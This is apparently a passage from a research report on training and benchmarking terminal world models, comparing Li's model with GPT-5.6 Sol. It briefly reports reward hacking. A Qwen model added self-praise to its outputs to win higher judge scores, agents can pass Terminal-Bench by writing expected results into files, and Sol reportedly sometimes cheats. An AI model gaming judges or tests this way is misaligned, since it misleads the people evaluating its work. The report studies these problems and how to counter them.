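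IBTimes UK reports that the method trained the model "without human-supervised data in that stage". This probably means that no person demonstrated commands, labelled outputs or graded predictions during that stage. That is quite believable, since the terminal supplies the correct answers automatically.

The phrase "self-discovered experience" leaves out much human work. The base model was almost certainly pretrained on human text, and it may also have been trained to follow instructions using human examples or ratings. Li's team presumably chose the exploration method, the limits on each session and when to stop training, and any of these choices could improve the result.

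People also wrote the terminal's commands, error messages and help pages, so a model that runs `man tar` and learns to predict the result is learning text that somebody wrote to explain `tar`. "Human-supervised" is narrower than "human-written", and it doesn't cover supervision by another AI model. A stronger model could have filtered the sessions or scored the predictions without making the statement false.

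### Where Qwen-AgentWorld's sessions came from

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026, has the best-documented training recipe for a terminal world model. The recipe used more than 10 million trajectories from three sources, covering seven domains: terminals, software engineering, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop operating systems, and tools connected through MCP (a standard way for models to call outside software).

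The main source of training data was a set of machines built for the purpose, where agents carried out automatically generated tasks in real environments. The Qwen team also gathered public records, including terminal recordings and logs from code repositories, which contained unusual workflows and rare errors that generated tasks would probably have missed. These records were messy and often incomplete, so specialised AI agents cleaned, divided and scored them. The team also reused trajectories from training the company's other models.

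| Stage | Source of the trajectories | Terminal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Agents doing generated tasks, and public records | Not broken down |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The company's existing agent trajectories | 1,580 |
| Reinforcement learning | The company's existing agent trajectories | 34,125 |

Much of this data also came without human supervision in the narrow sense, since agents typed the commands and real machines supplied the outputs. The important difference from Li's experiment is that Qwen's agents chose commands to finish tasks, so their sessions mostly cover states on the way to a goal. Li's model had no assigned task, so its sessions could include states that wouldn't come up in any sensible task.

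The cleaning probably widens this difference. Agents often fall into cycles of garbage output, error and retry, and the Qwen team's filter skips those turns while preserving the correct history for the next valid turn. This is reasonable for simulating competent work, but the same filter might remove some of the most useful examples from an exploration log, such as repeated failed attempts to call a program that each produce a slightly different error message.

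### Qwen-AgentWorld's three training stages

*Continued pretraining* uses the loss described above on trajectories without written reasoning. The team also added specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, because simulating a hospital's computer system, for instance, requires some medical knowledge.

Many outputs teach the model very little, so the team gave them less weight in training. It measured *overlap*, the share of the command's words that reappear in the output, and *novelty*, the share of the output's words that are absent from the command, along with two other statistics. The command `echo the build has finished` prints the last four of its five words, which gives an overlap of 80% and a novelty of zero. Only 5% of the tokens in outputs like this count towards the loss, whereas all of them count when `cat` prints a long, unfamiliar file. The uninformative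 outputs stay in the history, because later commands may depend on them. A good intrinsic reward discourages a model from typing commands with obvious results during exploration, and this weighting achieves some of the same effect afterwards.

*Supervised fine-tuning* then teaches the model to reason in words before it predicts. The team had a general-purpose reasoning model write three attempts at each of 10,250 predictions. A separate model chose the best attempt at each and discarded the example if even that one was too poor. This left 7,094 examples. Of the terminal candidates, 86.5% were kept, a higher share than in any other domain. The examples take their answers from the real outputs and their reasoning from the general-purpose model.

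*Reinforcement learning* comes last. The model predicts an output, and a judging model compares it with the real one and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The reward is the average score multiplied by five. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and awards either 0 or 25. The judge's reward and the program's are mixed in a ratio of nine to one. If this means a weighted average, a prediction that scores 5, 3, 4, 4 and 4 earns 20 from the judge, for a total of 20.5 if it passes the program's check or 18 if it fails.

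Simpler rewards worked badly. In one version, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely improved the model because the judge could not reliably tell a near-perfect prediction from the real output. In another, the judge compared each prediction with one from the model's starting version and picked the one closer to the real output. This improved the model, but slowly, because the judge's choices became unstable when both predictions were plausible.

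On the terminal part of AgentWorldBench, where scores run from 0 to 100, the three stages raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 46.1 to 54.0 and the larger one's from 55.3 to 57.7. The larger model gained less than a third as much, but it started above the smaller model's final score.

Training on terminals also improved scores in other domains. In a separate experiment, the team applied only the reinforcement learning stage, using only terminal data, to a Qwen model with no world-model training. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 steps. It also gained 11.8 points in search, 11.5 in software engineering and 5.0 in MCP tools. The team attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. That may be right, but the improvement in the other domains appeared within the first ten steps, which is very fast for acquiring knowledge. Some of it may have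 come from learning how to present an answer to the judge.

### Training agents to predict outputs as well

Developers usually train terminal agents on the actions in a trajectory and leave the outputs out of the loss. In September 2026, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested what happens when an agent learns to predict both. Their loss has a weight, λ, for the outputs:

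L = −[Σ_A log P(*y*ᵢ | *y*₍<ᵢ₎) + λ Σ_O log P(*y*ᵢ | *y*₍<ᵢ₎)] / (|A| + λ|O|)

A is the set of action tokens, O is the set of output tokens, and the agent predicts each token *y*ᵢ from everything before it. The agent learns only to act when λ = 0, while setting λ = 1 weights every action and output token equally. The outputs are already in the data, so training on them requires no extra data collection.

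The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters), on the same 50,000 terminal trajectories, which another AI model generated. Terminal outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. Some versions learned only the actions, some learned actions and outputs together, and some learned outputs first and then actions. All versions then went through the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 terminal tasks, where programs checked whether each attempt succeeded.

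Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, giving them 16 attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first for a single attempt on average and then for at least one success in 16:

| Training | 4B, one attempt | 4B, 16 attempts | 8B, one attempt | 8B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only, before reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.7 |
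| Actions and outputs, before reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Actions only, after reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Actions and outputs, after reinforcement learning | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Outputs first, then actions, after reinforcement learning | 5.3 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 23.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, predicting outputs brought little or no benefit and made the larger model slightly worse. After reinforcement learning, it helped the smaller model both on a single attempt and over 16 attempts, while it made the larger model less reliable on a single attempt but able to solve more tasks over 16. Raising λ strengthened that trade-off. On a separate set of 225 code-editing tasks, the smaller model succeeded on 13.9% of single attempts with output prediction and 9.7% without.

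The differences on Terminal-Bench are small. Over 16 attempts, the larger model leads by 24 solved tasks to 21, and the standard errors of the two scores are 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. These errors cover chance variation between attempts but not any variation that repeating the training might produce, so the result is promising but not yet settled.

More directly relevant to Li's experiment, the agents trained only on actions became worse at predicting terminal output than the base model they started from. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the *gradients*, the changes that each kind of token would make to the weights. At the start, the gradients for actions and outputs pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 would mean identical directions). Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the similarity fell to the level of noise. From then on, learning to act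 no longer taught the model to predict. By the end, the output gradient was about 41 times as large as the action gradient in the action-only model, and about half as large in the model trained on both.

Training a model heavily as an agent may therefore weaken its predictions, at least in models this small. Partly for this reason, a specialist trained on outputs could outperform a much more capable agent at predicting what a terminal will do.

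### How prediction training goes wrong

The most common failure is plausible but incorrect output. A model learns early that `wc -l` prints a number followed by a file name, but it learns to work out the correct number much later, if at all. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, factual accuracy improved the most in relative terms during reinforcement learning, by 11.3%, but remained the lowest of the five scores throughout.

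The average loss can hide this problem because some parts of the output are easy to predict. Every output in Zhang and colleagues' data began with the words "New Terminal Output:", and this header accounted for the largest early gain in prediction. Suppose the header contributes 8 bits to the loss and the ten tokens of real content contribute 30. A model that memorises the header and learns nothing else would still cut its loss by 21%, from 38 bits to 30. Zhang and colleagues measured headers, shell prompts, error lines and other text separately, and found real gains beyond the header.

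A judge's score can also be misleading. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen model began adding praise for itself to its predicted outputs, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The judge gave these outputs higher scores, even though real terminals rarely print such phrases. The team then required an exact match wherever the output was fully determined and used checking programs that praise could not influence. Training only on the loss over real outputs avoids this problem because it doesn't use a judge.

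A model that loses track of files makes more errors as more commands separate a change from a question about it. A developer can test for this with sessions like the `app.conf` example, adding more unrelated commands between the change and the question each time. If accuracy is high after two commands and poor after forty, the model can predict what the commands do but cannot keep track of their effects. The model may also repeat an earlier display, for instance by listing a file that `rm` has since deleted. The Qwen team removed examples from its phone, browser and desktop data in which an action had no visible effect, because such examples taught the model to copy the previous state. Applying the same rule to terminal data would be harmful if it removed commands such as `cd`, which normally print nothing but affect later commands.

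*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) adds a separate state tracker to the model that predicts the outputs. This seems sensible for long sessions, although the tracker can record the state incorrectly, and a wrong entry might cause wrong predictions for the rest of the session.

Developers can easily miss memorisation if they split their data carelessly. The history for step 31 of a session contains the output of step 30, so if step 31 is in the training set and step 30 is in the test set, the model has already been trained on the answer. Each session therefore needs to go entirely into the training set or the test set. This may still not be enough for explored data, because a model that keeps returning to a saved state produces many sessions with the same beginning. Developers can check for memorisation by changing a file name or a number early in the history and seeing whether the prediction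 changes with it.

Training examples that begin the same way can also disrupt training. When the Qwen team used several examples from each trajectory for reinforcement learning, training quickly collapsed. The team fixed this by using only one example per trajectory. An explorer that starts every session with the same few commands could plausibly cause a similar problem.

The model's errors are hardest to detect on commands that the explorer never tried. The base model may have learned something about these commands in pretraining, but the new training does not correct its mistakes. Test sessions from the same explorer won't reveal the problem because they have the same gaps. Sessions recorded by people or other agents are a better test, especially if developers compare the loss for each program with the number of times it appeared in training. Developers can then send the explorer back to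 fill the gaps, perhaps starting with programs that have high losses and few examples, provided the sandbox has them installed. *Introducing PROWL* (Hawke, 2026) describes a similar idea for video games, in which an agent explores to improve a world model's performance.

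## Testing how well a model predicts a terminal

A test for a terminal world model has the same form as its training. Researchers record sessions that the model has not trained on, give it everything up to a chosen command, and compare the output it predicts with the real output.

The model always gets the true history, even after answering an earlier question about the same session wrongly, so its mistakes can't build up. When a model simulates a whole session, it has to rely on its own earlier predictions, and one invented file can make everything that follows wrong. It may therefore do worse at this than its test score suggests.

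Researchers could score a model's predictions with the loss used in training, but that requires probabilities that companies rarely disclose for commercial models such as Sol. Tests that include commercial models usually grade the written answer instead.

### The terminal questions in AgentWorldBench

The Qwen team built AgentWorldBench from the tasks in nine established benchmarks. Five AI models carried out the tasks in real environments, and the team drew both the questions and the correct answers from their logs. The test has 2,170 questions across the same seven domains as the team's world models. About 354 of the questions (16.3%) are in the terminal domain.

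Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced terminal sessions, working on the tasks in Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0 respectively. The other three, all Qwen models, worked only on phones, browsers and desktops. Since both Claude models were trying to complete tasks, the terminal questions probably include few of the odd or aimless commands that an explorer like Li's might try.

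The team took the first step, the last step and three random steps in between from each terminal session, then kept a random half of all the resulting questions. The model has no history to rely on at the first step and the most to keep track of at the last. Keeping half of five questions per session implies roughly 140 terminal sessions, so many of the 354 questions share a session with another. A terminal question has about 12,900 tokens of context on average, the least of any domain, compared with 59,300 for a question about MCP tools.

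In the standard version of the test, which *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* used in October 2026, the model receives the Qwen team's official instructions along with the session. In the team's terminal format, an action is a set of keystrokes and a waiting time. For example, `{"keystrokes": "ls -la\n", "duration": 0.1}` means the agent types `ls -la`, presses Enter and looks at the screen a tenth of a second later. The agent can also interrupt a running program or type inside a text editor, so the model sometimes has to predict a screen that isn't the output of a command.

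### One answer, marked two ways

Suppose that an agent has just created a file called `app.conf`, which contains the line `port=9090`, and a folder called `logs`. It then types `ls -l` to list the current folder in detail. The real terminal prints:

```
total 8
-rw-r--r-- 1 root root   10 Jun  3 14:07 app.conf
drwxr-xr-x 2 root root 4096 Jun  3 14:07 logs
```

The 10 is the file's size in bytes, and 14:07 is the time the file and the folder last changed. A model predicts this listing correctly except that it writes 14:12 on both lines.

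An exact-match test gives the prediction 0, the same score as a blank page. A program could replace every timestamp with a placeholder before comparing, and the prediction would then score 1. But someone has to write a rule like this for every unpredictable detail, without removing anything that matters.

AgentWorldBench instead uses an AI judge, which compares the prediction with the real output and gives 1 to 5 marks on the same five dimensions as in the Qwen team's reinforcement learning:

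| Dimension | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Format | The layout, line breaks and command prompt follow the real output |
| Factuality | The contents are correct |
| Consistency | The output fits everything that happened earlier in the session |
| Realism | The commands behave as they would on a real machine, with believable values |
| Quality | Nothing important is missing, and there is no padding |

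The average of the five marks, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, is the score. The judge's instructions also set different standards for different kinds of content:

| Content | Standard | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the command and the session so far | Exact match | The names `app.conf` and `logs`, and the size of the file |
| On the machine before the session began | Right format, believable | Any older files in the folder |
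| Times, process numbers and similar details | Right format, believable | 14:07 |

The prediction should therefore get 5 marks on every dimension despite the wrong time. A file size of 9 bytes would count as an error, because `port=9090` has nine characters and the newline adds a tenth. Leaving out `logs` would be worse, because it would make the listing wrong, incomplete and inconsistent with the earlier command. If the judge gave 2 marks each for Factuality, Consistency and Quality and 5 each for the other two dimensions, the average would be 3.2, or a score of 64 if each mark is worth 20 points.

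The lenient standard for older files is fair, since no model can reliably predict what a particular machine contained before the session. However, a model that has explored Linux machines at length may be able to list exactly which files a fresh installation contains, and it will get little more credit for this than a model that makes up a plausible list. Most of the credit is for predicting how commands behave and tracking what the session has changed.

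### Choosing the judge

*Qwen-AgentWorld* compared Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for the job. Each model saw pairs of outputs in random order, one from a real machine and one from a world model, and had to pick the real one. GPT-5.2 was right most often, so the team chose it.

GPT-5.2 was also the strictest judge, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient. But all three judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 (1 would mean identical orders). The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but scores from different judges are not comparable. The instructions Qwen published with its smaller world model specify a dated version of GPT-5.2 for this reason or a similar one.

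The three judges can agree and still be wrong, because all are language models and may favor the same kind of polished answer. The reference output reduces this risk, because each judge only has to spot differences from it rather than work out what the terminal should have printed.

### Published scores

The team also wrote programs that check some predictions by fixed rules. The programs test whether a model can follow an added instruction about the outcome (for example, that an installation must fail), produce an error when a command should fail, and remember changes from earlier in the session. These results don't count toward the main score, which comes entirely from the judge.

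The rules depend partly on AI judging. The team kept only the checks whose results matched the judge's marks on sample answers, and it used a judging model to find wrong answers that the programs could accept.

These are the terminal results for the leading systems, along with the Qwen models before and after world-model training. The first column of numbers is the judge's score, and the others give the percentage of checks passed:

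| Model | Judge's score | All checks | Added instructions | Errors | Earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger | 57.7 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 77.7 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 56.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.0 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5, larger (untrained) | 55.3 | 51.8 | 47.0 | 65.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, smaller | 54.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
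| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 88.7 | 53.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 49.4 | 73.3 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.3 | 57.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.5, smaller (untrained) | 46.1 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 50.0 | 28.0 |

The judge's scores for the 16 models differ by less than one mark on its five-mark scale. MiniMax-M2.7 scored lowest, at 41.6. Nearly every model in the table is weakest at remembering earlier changes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on that skill, at 56.1%.

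The comparison predates Sol, and the strongest OpenAI model in it was GPT-5.4, whose results depend heavily on the scoring method. The judge ranked it seventh, four points behind the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model. The programs ranked it second of the 15 models they checked, 5.5 points ahead of the same Qwen model. This may be because the judge also scores layout, style and length, which a model can learn from training on real terminal logs, while the programs check only a few specific facts. But world-model training also improved accuracy on those facts, raising the larger Qwen model's score by 10.8 points on the programs' checks and by 2.4 points with the judge.

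Claude models took three of the top four places in the judge's ranking. Claude models had also typed all the commands in the test, and familiar habits might have made those sessions easier for the tested Claude models to follow. But any such advantage is probably small, because Claude models also produced the software engineering sessions, and GPT-5.4 beat all three tested Claude models on those.

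### AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2

Li's model beat Sol on a different benchmark, AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2. It is unclear who made it, whether it derives from the Qwen team's benchmark, how many questions it has and how it is scored. The scores of Li's model, its base model, Sol and any other competitors are also unclear, so the size of the win is unknown.

The name would suit a second version of the Qwen team's terminal questions. Either the Qwen team or Induction Labs could have made one, because the original questions, the judge's instructions and the scoring code are all free to download. A new version would be useful because the answers are also free to download, so any model trained since their release may have seen them.

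If the new benchmark uses the same kind of judge, a lead of one or two points would be modest, smaller than the larger Qwen model's gain from world-model training. A lead of ten points would be larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. If the benchmark uses exact matching or program checks instead, the published scores can't be used to judge how large a lead is.

IBTimes UK calls the benchmark "held-out", but how much this proves depends on what exactly the researchers kept apart:

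| Kept out of training | What training could still include | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | The rest of the same session, which may reveal the answer | Very little, since the model may have memorised the session |
| Whole sessions | Other sessions with the same files and a similar aim | The model can predict familiar work |
| Whole tasks | Different work on an identical machine | The model can predict new work on a familiar system |
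| Certain commands | Other commands on an identical machine | The model can work out how an untried program behaves |
| Whole environments | Machines with different software and files | The model has learned how terminals behave in general |

AgentWorldBench draws its questions from benchmarks that contributed nothing to the Qwen team's training data. This fairly strict separation by source rules out shared tasks, although two unrelated benchmarks can still run on similar versions of Linux.

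In Li's experiment, testing on new machines matters more than testing on new tasks. An explorer without a goal is unlikely to reproduce a session in which an agent was repairing a particular program, so holding out tasks wouldn't make the test much harder. But if the test sessions came from the same sandbox the explorer used, Li's model would have trained extensively on its files, programs and error messages, and a win would be much less impressive than one on unfamiliar machines.

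### How Terminal-Bench differs

Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can finish a job. It is easy to confuse with AgentWorldBench, partly because AgentWorldBench takes its terminal questions from agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks.

*Terminal-Bench*, the paper behind version 2.0 of the benchmark, describes 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the result. The tasks include compiling software, finding bugs and administering systems, according to EvalScope's guide, *Terminal-Bench-2.0*. An agent works inside an isolated container and scores either 0 or 1 on each task.

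For instance, Terminal-Bench would give full marks to an agent that repairs a program after eleven commands, even if it failed to predict half of the outputs. AgentWorldBench would turn some of those commands into questions and score only how well a model predicts their outputs.

| | AgentWorldBench, terminal part | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives | A recorded session and the next action | A job and a working terminal |
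| The model produces | The output it expects | Commands, until the job is done |
| Scoring | An AI judge marks each prediction | Programs check the final result |
| A score of 60 means | An average mark, on a scale of 0 to 100 | The agent completed 60% of the tasks |

GPT-5.6 Sol set its record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an update from May 2026, but the model's exact score is unclear. When the paper on version 2.0 came out, the best agents completed fewer than 65% of the tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (October 2026) cites a system, StateM, that reached 95.3% on version 2.1 by improving the *harness*, the software and settings through which a model takes a test. A Terminal-Bench score therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and the benchmark has little room left to distinguish the best systems.

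Terminal-Bench is also easier to cheat on. An agent can sometimes pass the tests without doing the job, for example by writing the expected result straight into a file. This is a concern with Sol because, as Buntz reports, OpenAI wrote in its system card that the model sometimes cheats. A model that predicts a hidden output has no working terminal to tamper with, although it may still learn to write answers that an AI judge scores too highly.

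## Judging the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

Li's model beat Sol at predicting a terminal, but we can't tell why from the win alone. The model may have learned a great deal from its own exploration, or its base model may already have matched Sol at this task. The test conditions may also have put Sol at a disadvantage.

Three claims are easy to run together here:

- Li's model predicts terminals better than GPT-5.6 Sol.
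- Training on terminal experience improves a model's predictions.
- Experience that a model chooses for itself improves them more than the same amount of experience from another source.

The win over Sol directly supports only a claim about how the two models compare. Sol has a different developer, different training data and probably a very different size, and any of these could explain the gap. Showing that the training helped requires comparing Li's model with its own base model. Showing that the model's choices helped requires comparing copies of the same base model, each trained on experience from a different source.

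IBTimes UK calls the win "a concrete test" of whether a model's own exploration can produce useful training data. Usefulness is a modest standard, because the data would meet it if the trained model beat its base model, even if data from ordinary sessions would have worked just as well.

### One win, two explanations

Suppose that Li's model scored 62 and Sol scored 56 on a test marked from 0 to 100. Both columns of invented scores below fit that result:

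| Model | If the base model was strong | If the exploration was strong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | 56 |
| Base model, before terminal training | 60 | 50 |
| Same base, trained on random exploration | 61 | 53 |
| Same base, trained on sessions with assigned tasks | 62 | 56 |
| Same base, trained on human sessions | 62 | 55 |
| Same base, trained on self-chosen sessions | 62 | 62 |

If a strong base model explains the win, Li would have been four points ahead of Sol before exploring, and task sessions would have added the other two points just as well. If exploration explains it, the base model would have started six points behind Sol, and self-chosen sessions would have added six points more than the next best source.

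Published scores make the strong-base explanation quite plausible. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* tested Sol on the original AgentWorldBench terminal questions, where it scored 55.8 with the standard instructions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 60.7 under the same conditions. Before any world-model training, the larger Qwen3.5 model scored 55.3 and the smaller one 46.1. A developer could start well ahead of Sol or well behind it, depending on the base model. Li's benchmark may contain different questions, so these scores can't be applied to it directly, but they show that beating Sol at this kind of prediction does not require exploration.

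### The four controls

It is unclear whether Li compared the trained model with its base model, or with models trained on random, task-driven or human sessions. Each comparison would rule out a different explanation for the win.

The untrained base model is the easiest control to run, since it requires no new training. It can be misleading, though, if the model can predict the terminal's output but adds explanations or gets the layout wrong. A better control would be the base model trained on a few hundred ordinary examples to teach it the answer format. Any remaining gap would then more likely come from knowledge of terminals.

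The informative control for random exploration is the same language model, told to explore widely in the same sandbox but given no intrinsic reward. Li must already have had some other exploration run as a baseline for the fivefold diversity figure, and training a second predictor on it would have been a natural extra step.

A model trained on sessions with assigned tasks would be harder to beat. The original AgentWorldBench questions come from agents carrying out tasks, so if Li's version does the same, that model has trained on the kind of behaviour it is tested on. A win for a model trained on self-chosen experience would be especially convincing given that disadvantage.

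In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,530 validated tasks in 18 categories from 80,870 terminal recordings that people had made during real work. Training on such recordings would provide the human control, but people made them on many different machines, so a difference in scores could come from the variety of machines rather than from who chose the commands. Researchers could partly separate these effects by replaying the human commands in the explorer's sandbox, although many would fail without the original files.

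A fair comparison would give all these models equal amounts of data and computation. Matching the number of output tokens and training steps is fairer than matching the number of commands, because one `cat` on a long file can print more text than a hundred uses of `cd`.

The compute used to collect the data matters too. Suppose a self-chosen session takes three times as much compute as a random one, because the explorer and its reward also need training. Self-chosen sessions might then win when both methods get equal data, but the random explorer might catch up when both get equal compute, because it would collect three times as many sessions. An equal-data test shows whether the sessions are better, but an equal-compute test is needed to show whether the method is worth using.

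Other research supports the general value of terminal training fairly well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* included the base-model control, and its world-model training added 7.8 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. There is less evidence for the value of self-chosen experience. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a novelty bonus based on the pretrained model's internal activity. The bonus significantly improved the diversity of the models' answers and their chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

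That result concerns finding solutions rather than predicting an environment. Keller and colleagues' comparison of intrinsic rewards is closer to Li's experiment, but none of their agents explored a terminal. Self-chosen commands could plausibly make better training data for a terminal predictor, but the controls are needed to establish that.

### A specialist against a general model

One objection to the comparison is that Li's model trained for exactly the skill on the test, while OpenAI built Sol for a very wide range of work, so the win doesn't show that Li's training method is better. Sol may even be at a disadvantage, if Zhang and colleagues' finding that training on actions can weaken the prediction of outputs holds for models of its size.

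Given this objection, the win doesn't prove that Li's model is more capable than Sol overall, or that exploring is valuable. But a small model that beats a frontier model at a useful subtask is valuable even if training on the domain explains the whole gain, because developers who need terminal predictions can use it for that job.

The comparison matters in practice because of cost. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, a directly prompted Sol cost about four cents and took 26 seconds per prediction. At that rate, predicting every output in a fifty-command session would cost about $2 and take more than twenty minutes, and 100,000 such sessions would cost about $200,000. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time, scored 54.0 on the same questions, within two points of Sol. A model of that size that beat Sol would be a practical advance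 even without a new theory of exploration.

If any terminal data would have produced the gain, developers can use existing logs and skip the exploration. But the same method might help in environments with few logs if the gain came from self-chosen data.

### Reasoning effort and instructions

GPT-5.6 Sol can be tested under different conditions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, Sol is the only one of the three GPT-5.6 models with a maximum reasoning level and an "ultra mode" that delegates work to several agents. OpenAI reports that all three models improved strongly on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with more reasoning. It is unclear what reasoning level, instructions or examples Sol had in Li's comparison.

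OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. With the benchmark's official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI changed two settings, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

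The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary.

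OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score. The benchmark's makers chose a simple harness to make weaknesses visible and treat all models alike. OpenAI replies that people who use Sol in its products get the other settings. Both tests are legitimate, but the benchmark's compares models under identical conditions, while OpenAI's measures what Sol can do when a developer sets it up properly.

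Those two settings would probably make little difference in a test like AgentWorldBench. Each question there is separate, so Sol has no earlier reasoning to lose, and the average terminal question is short enough to fit comfortably within its limits. Other parts of a harness do affect terminal prediction, however. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* ran Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same terminal questions in five ways:

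| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, one reply | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| Standard instructions and five similar steps from past sessions | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Standard instructions and a written guide to the environment | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Agent harness, without the guide | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| Agent harness with the guide and a record of the session's state | 65.4 | 64.1 |

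Sol goes from 4.9 points behind DeepSeek in the first row to 1.3 points ahead in the last, though neither model's weights changed. The plain agent harness, which lets a model take more than one step before answering, added 4.3 points for Sol, even though it cost slightly less per prediction than the standard method and took 17 seconds instead of 26.

So if Li's model beat a plainly prompted Sol by four points, a better harness for Sol might have erased the lead. It would be much less likely to erase a lead of fifteen points.

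Test instructions can also favour a specialist, which is trained with the same or very similar instructions, while a rival gets them for the first time in the test. To develop the instructions for its own training, the Qwen team used an AI agent that drafted them, tested them on real sessions, studied the errors and revised the draft ten times. The team ran 12 of these searches in parallel. A fair test would allow Sol a similar search, using practice sessions that are not part of the benchmark.

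### Examples in context

A general model can also learn from terminal sessions in its prompt, without any training. Adding five similar steps from past sessions raised Sol's score by 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.1. In the full system in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Sol worked through 20 recorded sessions in advance and turned them into a guide with rules, formats and real examples, which it could consult during the test.

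One version had only a list of possible actions and things to keep track of. Adding real examples to it raised the score by about 2.5 points, while adding general rules without examples didn't help. With 36 sessions instead of 20, the full system reached 66.4, and the score was still rising.

These results suggest a control for Li's experiment, in which Sol could consult the explorer's own sessions. If Sol then caught up with Li's model, that would show the sessions are valuable, but that training on them has little advantage over looking things up. If Sol stayed behind, training would have taught Li's model something that a few retrieved examples can't supply, such as a reliable sense of what hundreds of commands do to a file system. Repeating this with random sessions of the same length would measure the value of self-chosen experience without training a new model.

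### Overlap between explored and test sessions

A model has an advantage on questions that resemble its training data, and a few such questions can account for much of a lead. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* measured this overlap for its written guide, which was based on 20 sessions from Terminal-Bench 2.0, also the source of many of the test sessions. The researchers had excluded sessions that strongly overlapped with the test, but 42 of the 354 questions still concerned a task that appeared in the guide's sessions.

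| Questions | Number | Sol's gain from the guide and state record | DeepSeek's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task absent from the guide's sessions | 312 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Task present in the guide's sessions | 42 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

The familiar tasks made up 12% of the questions but accounted for about 39% of Sol's total gain and nearly three-quarters of DeepSeek's. On unfamiliar tasks, DeepSeek's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

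Li's explorer had no tasks, so any overlap between its training and the test would more likely be in the programs and files it used. Researchers could group the test questions by how often the explorer had run the same program or opened the same file, then compare the model's lead in each group. A larger lead on familiar programs wouldn't be suspicious, since exploration is meant to teach the model what programs do, but a lead that appeared only on files from the explorer's own sandbox would be much less impressive.

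Overlap could also help Sol. Buntz reported that OpenAI led Sol's launch with its Terminal-Bench score, so Sol may have trained on many sessions like those in Terminal-Bench. If it did, a loss on questions drawn from such sessions would be harder to excuse.

### What the judge rewards

If the benchmark uses an AI judge, a model can gain points for layout without knowing any more about what commands do. The five separate marks for Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash illustrate this well:

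| Dimension | Sol, standard instructions | Sol, agent harness | DeepSeek, standard instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 66.2 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Factuality | 41.7 | 44.8 | 44.9 |
| Consistency | 65.2 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| Realism | 52.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| Quality | 52.9 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 55.8 | 60.1 | 60.7 |

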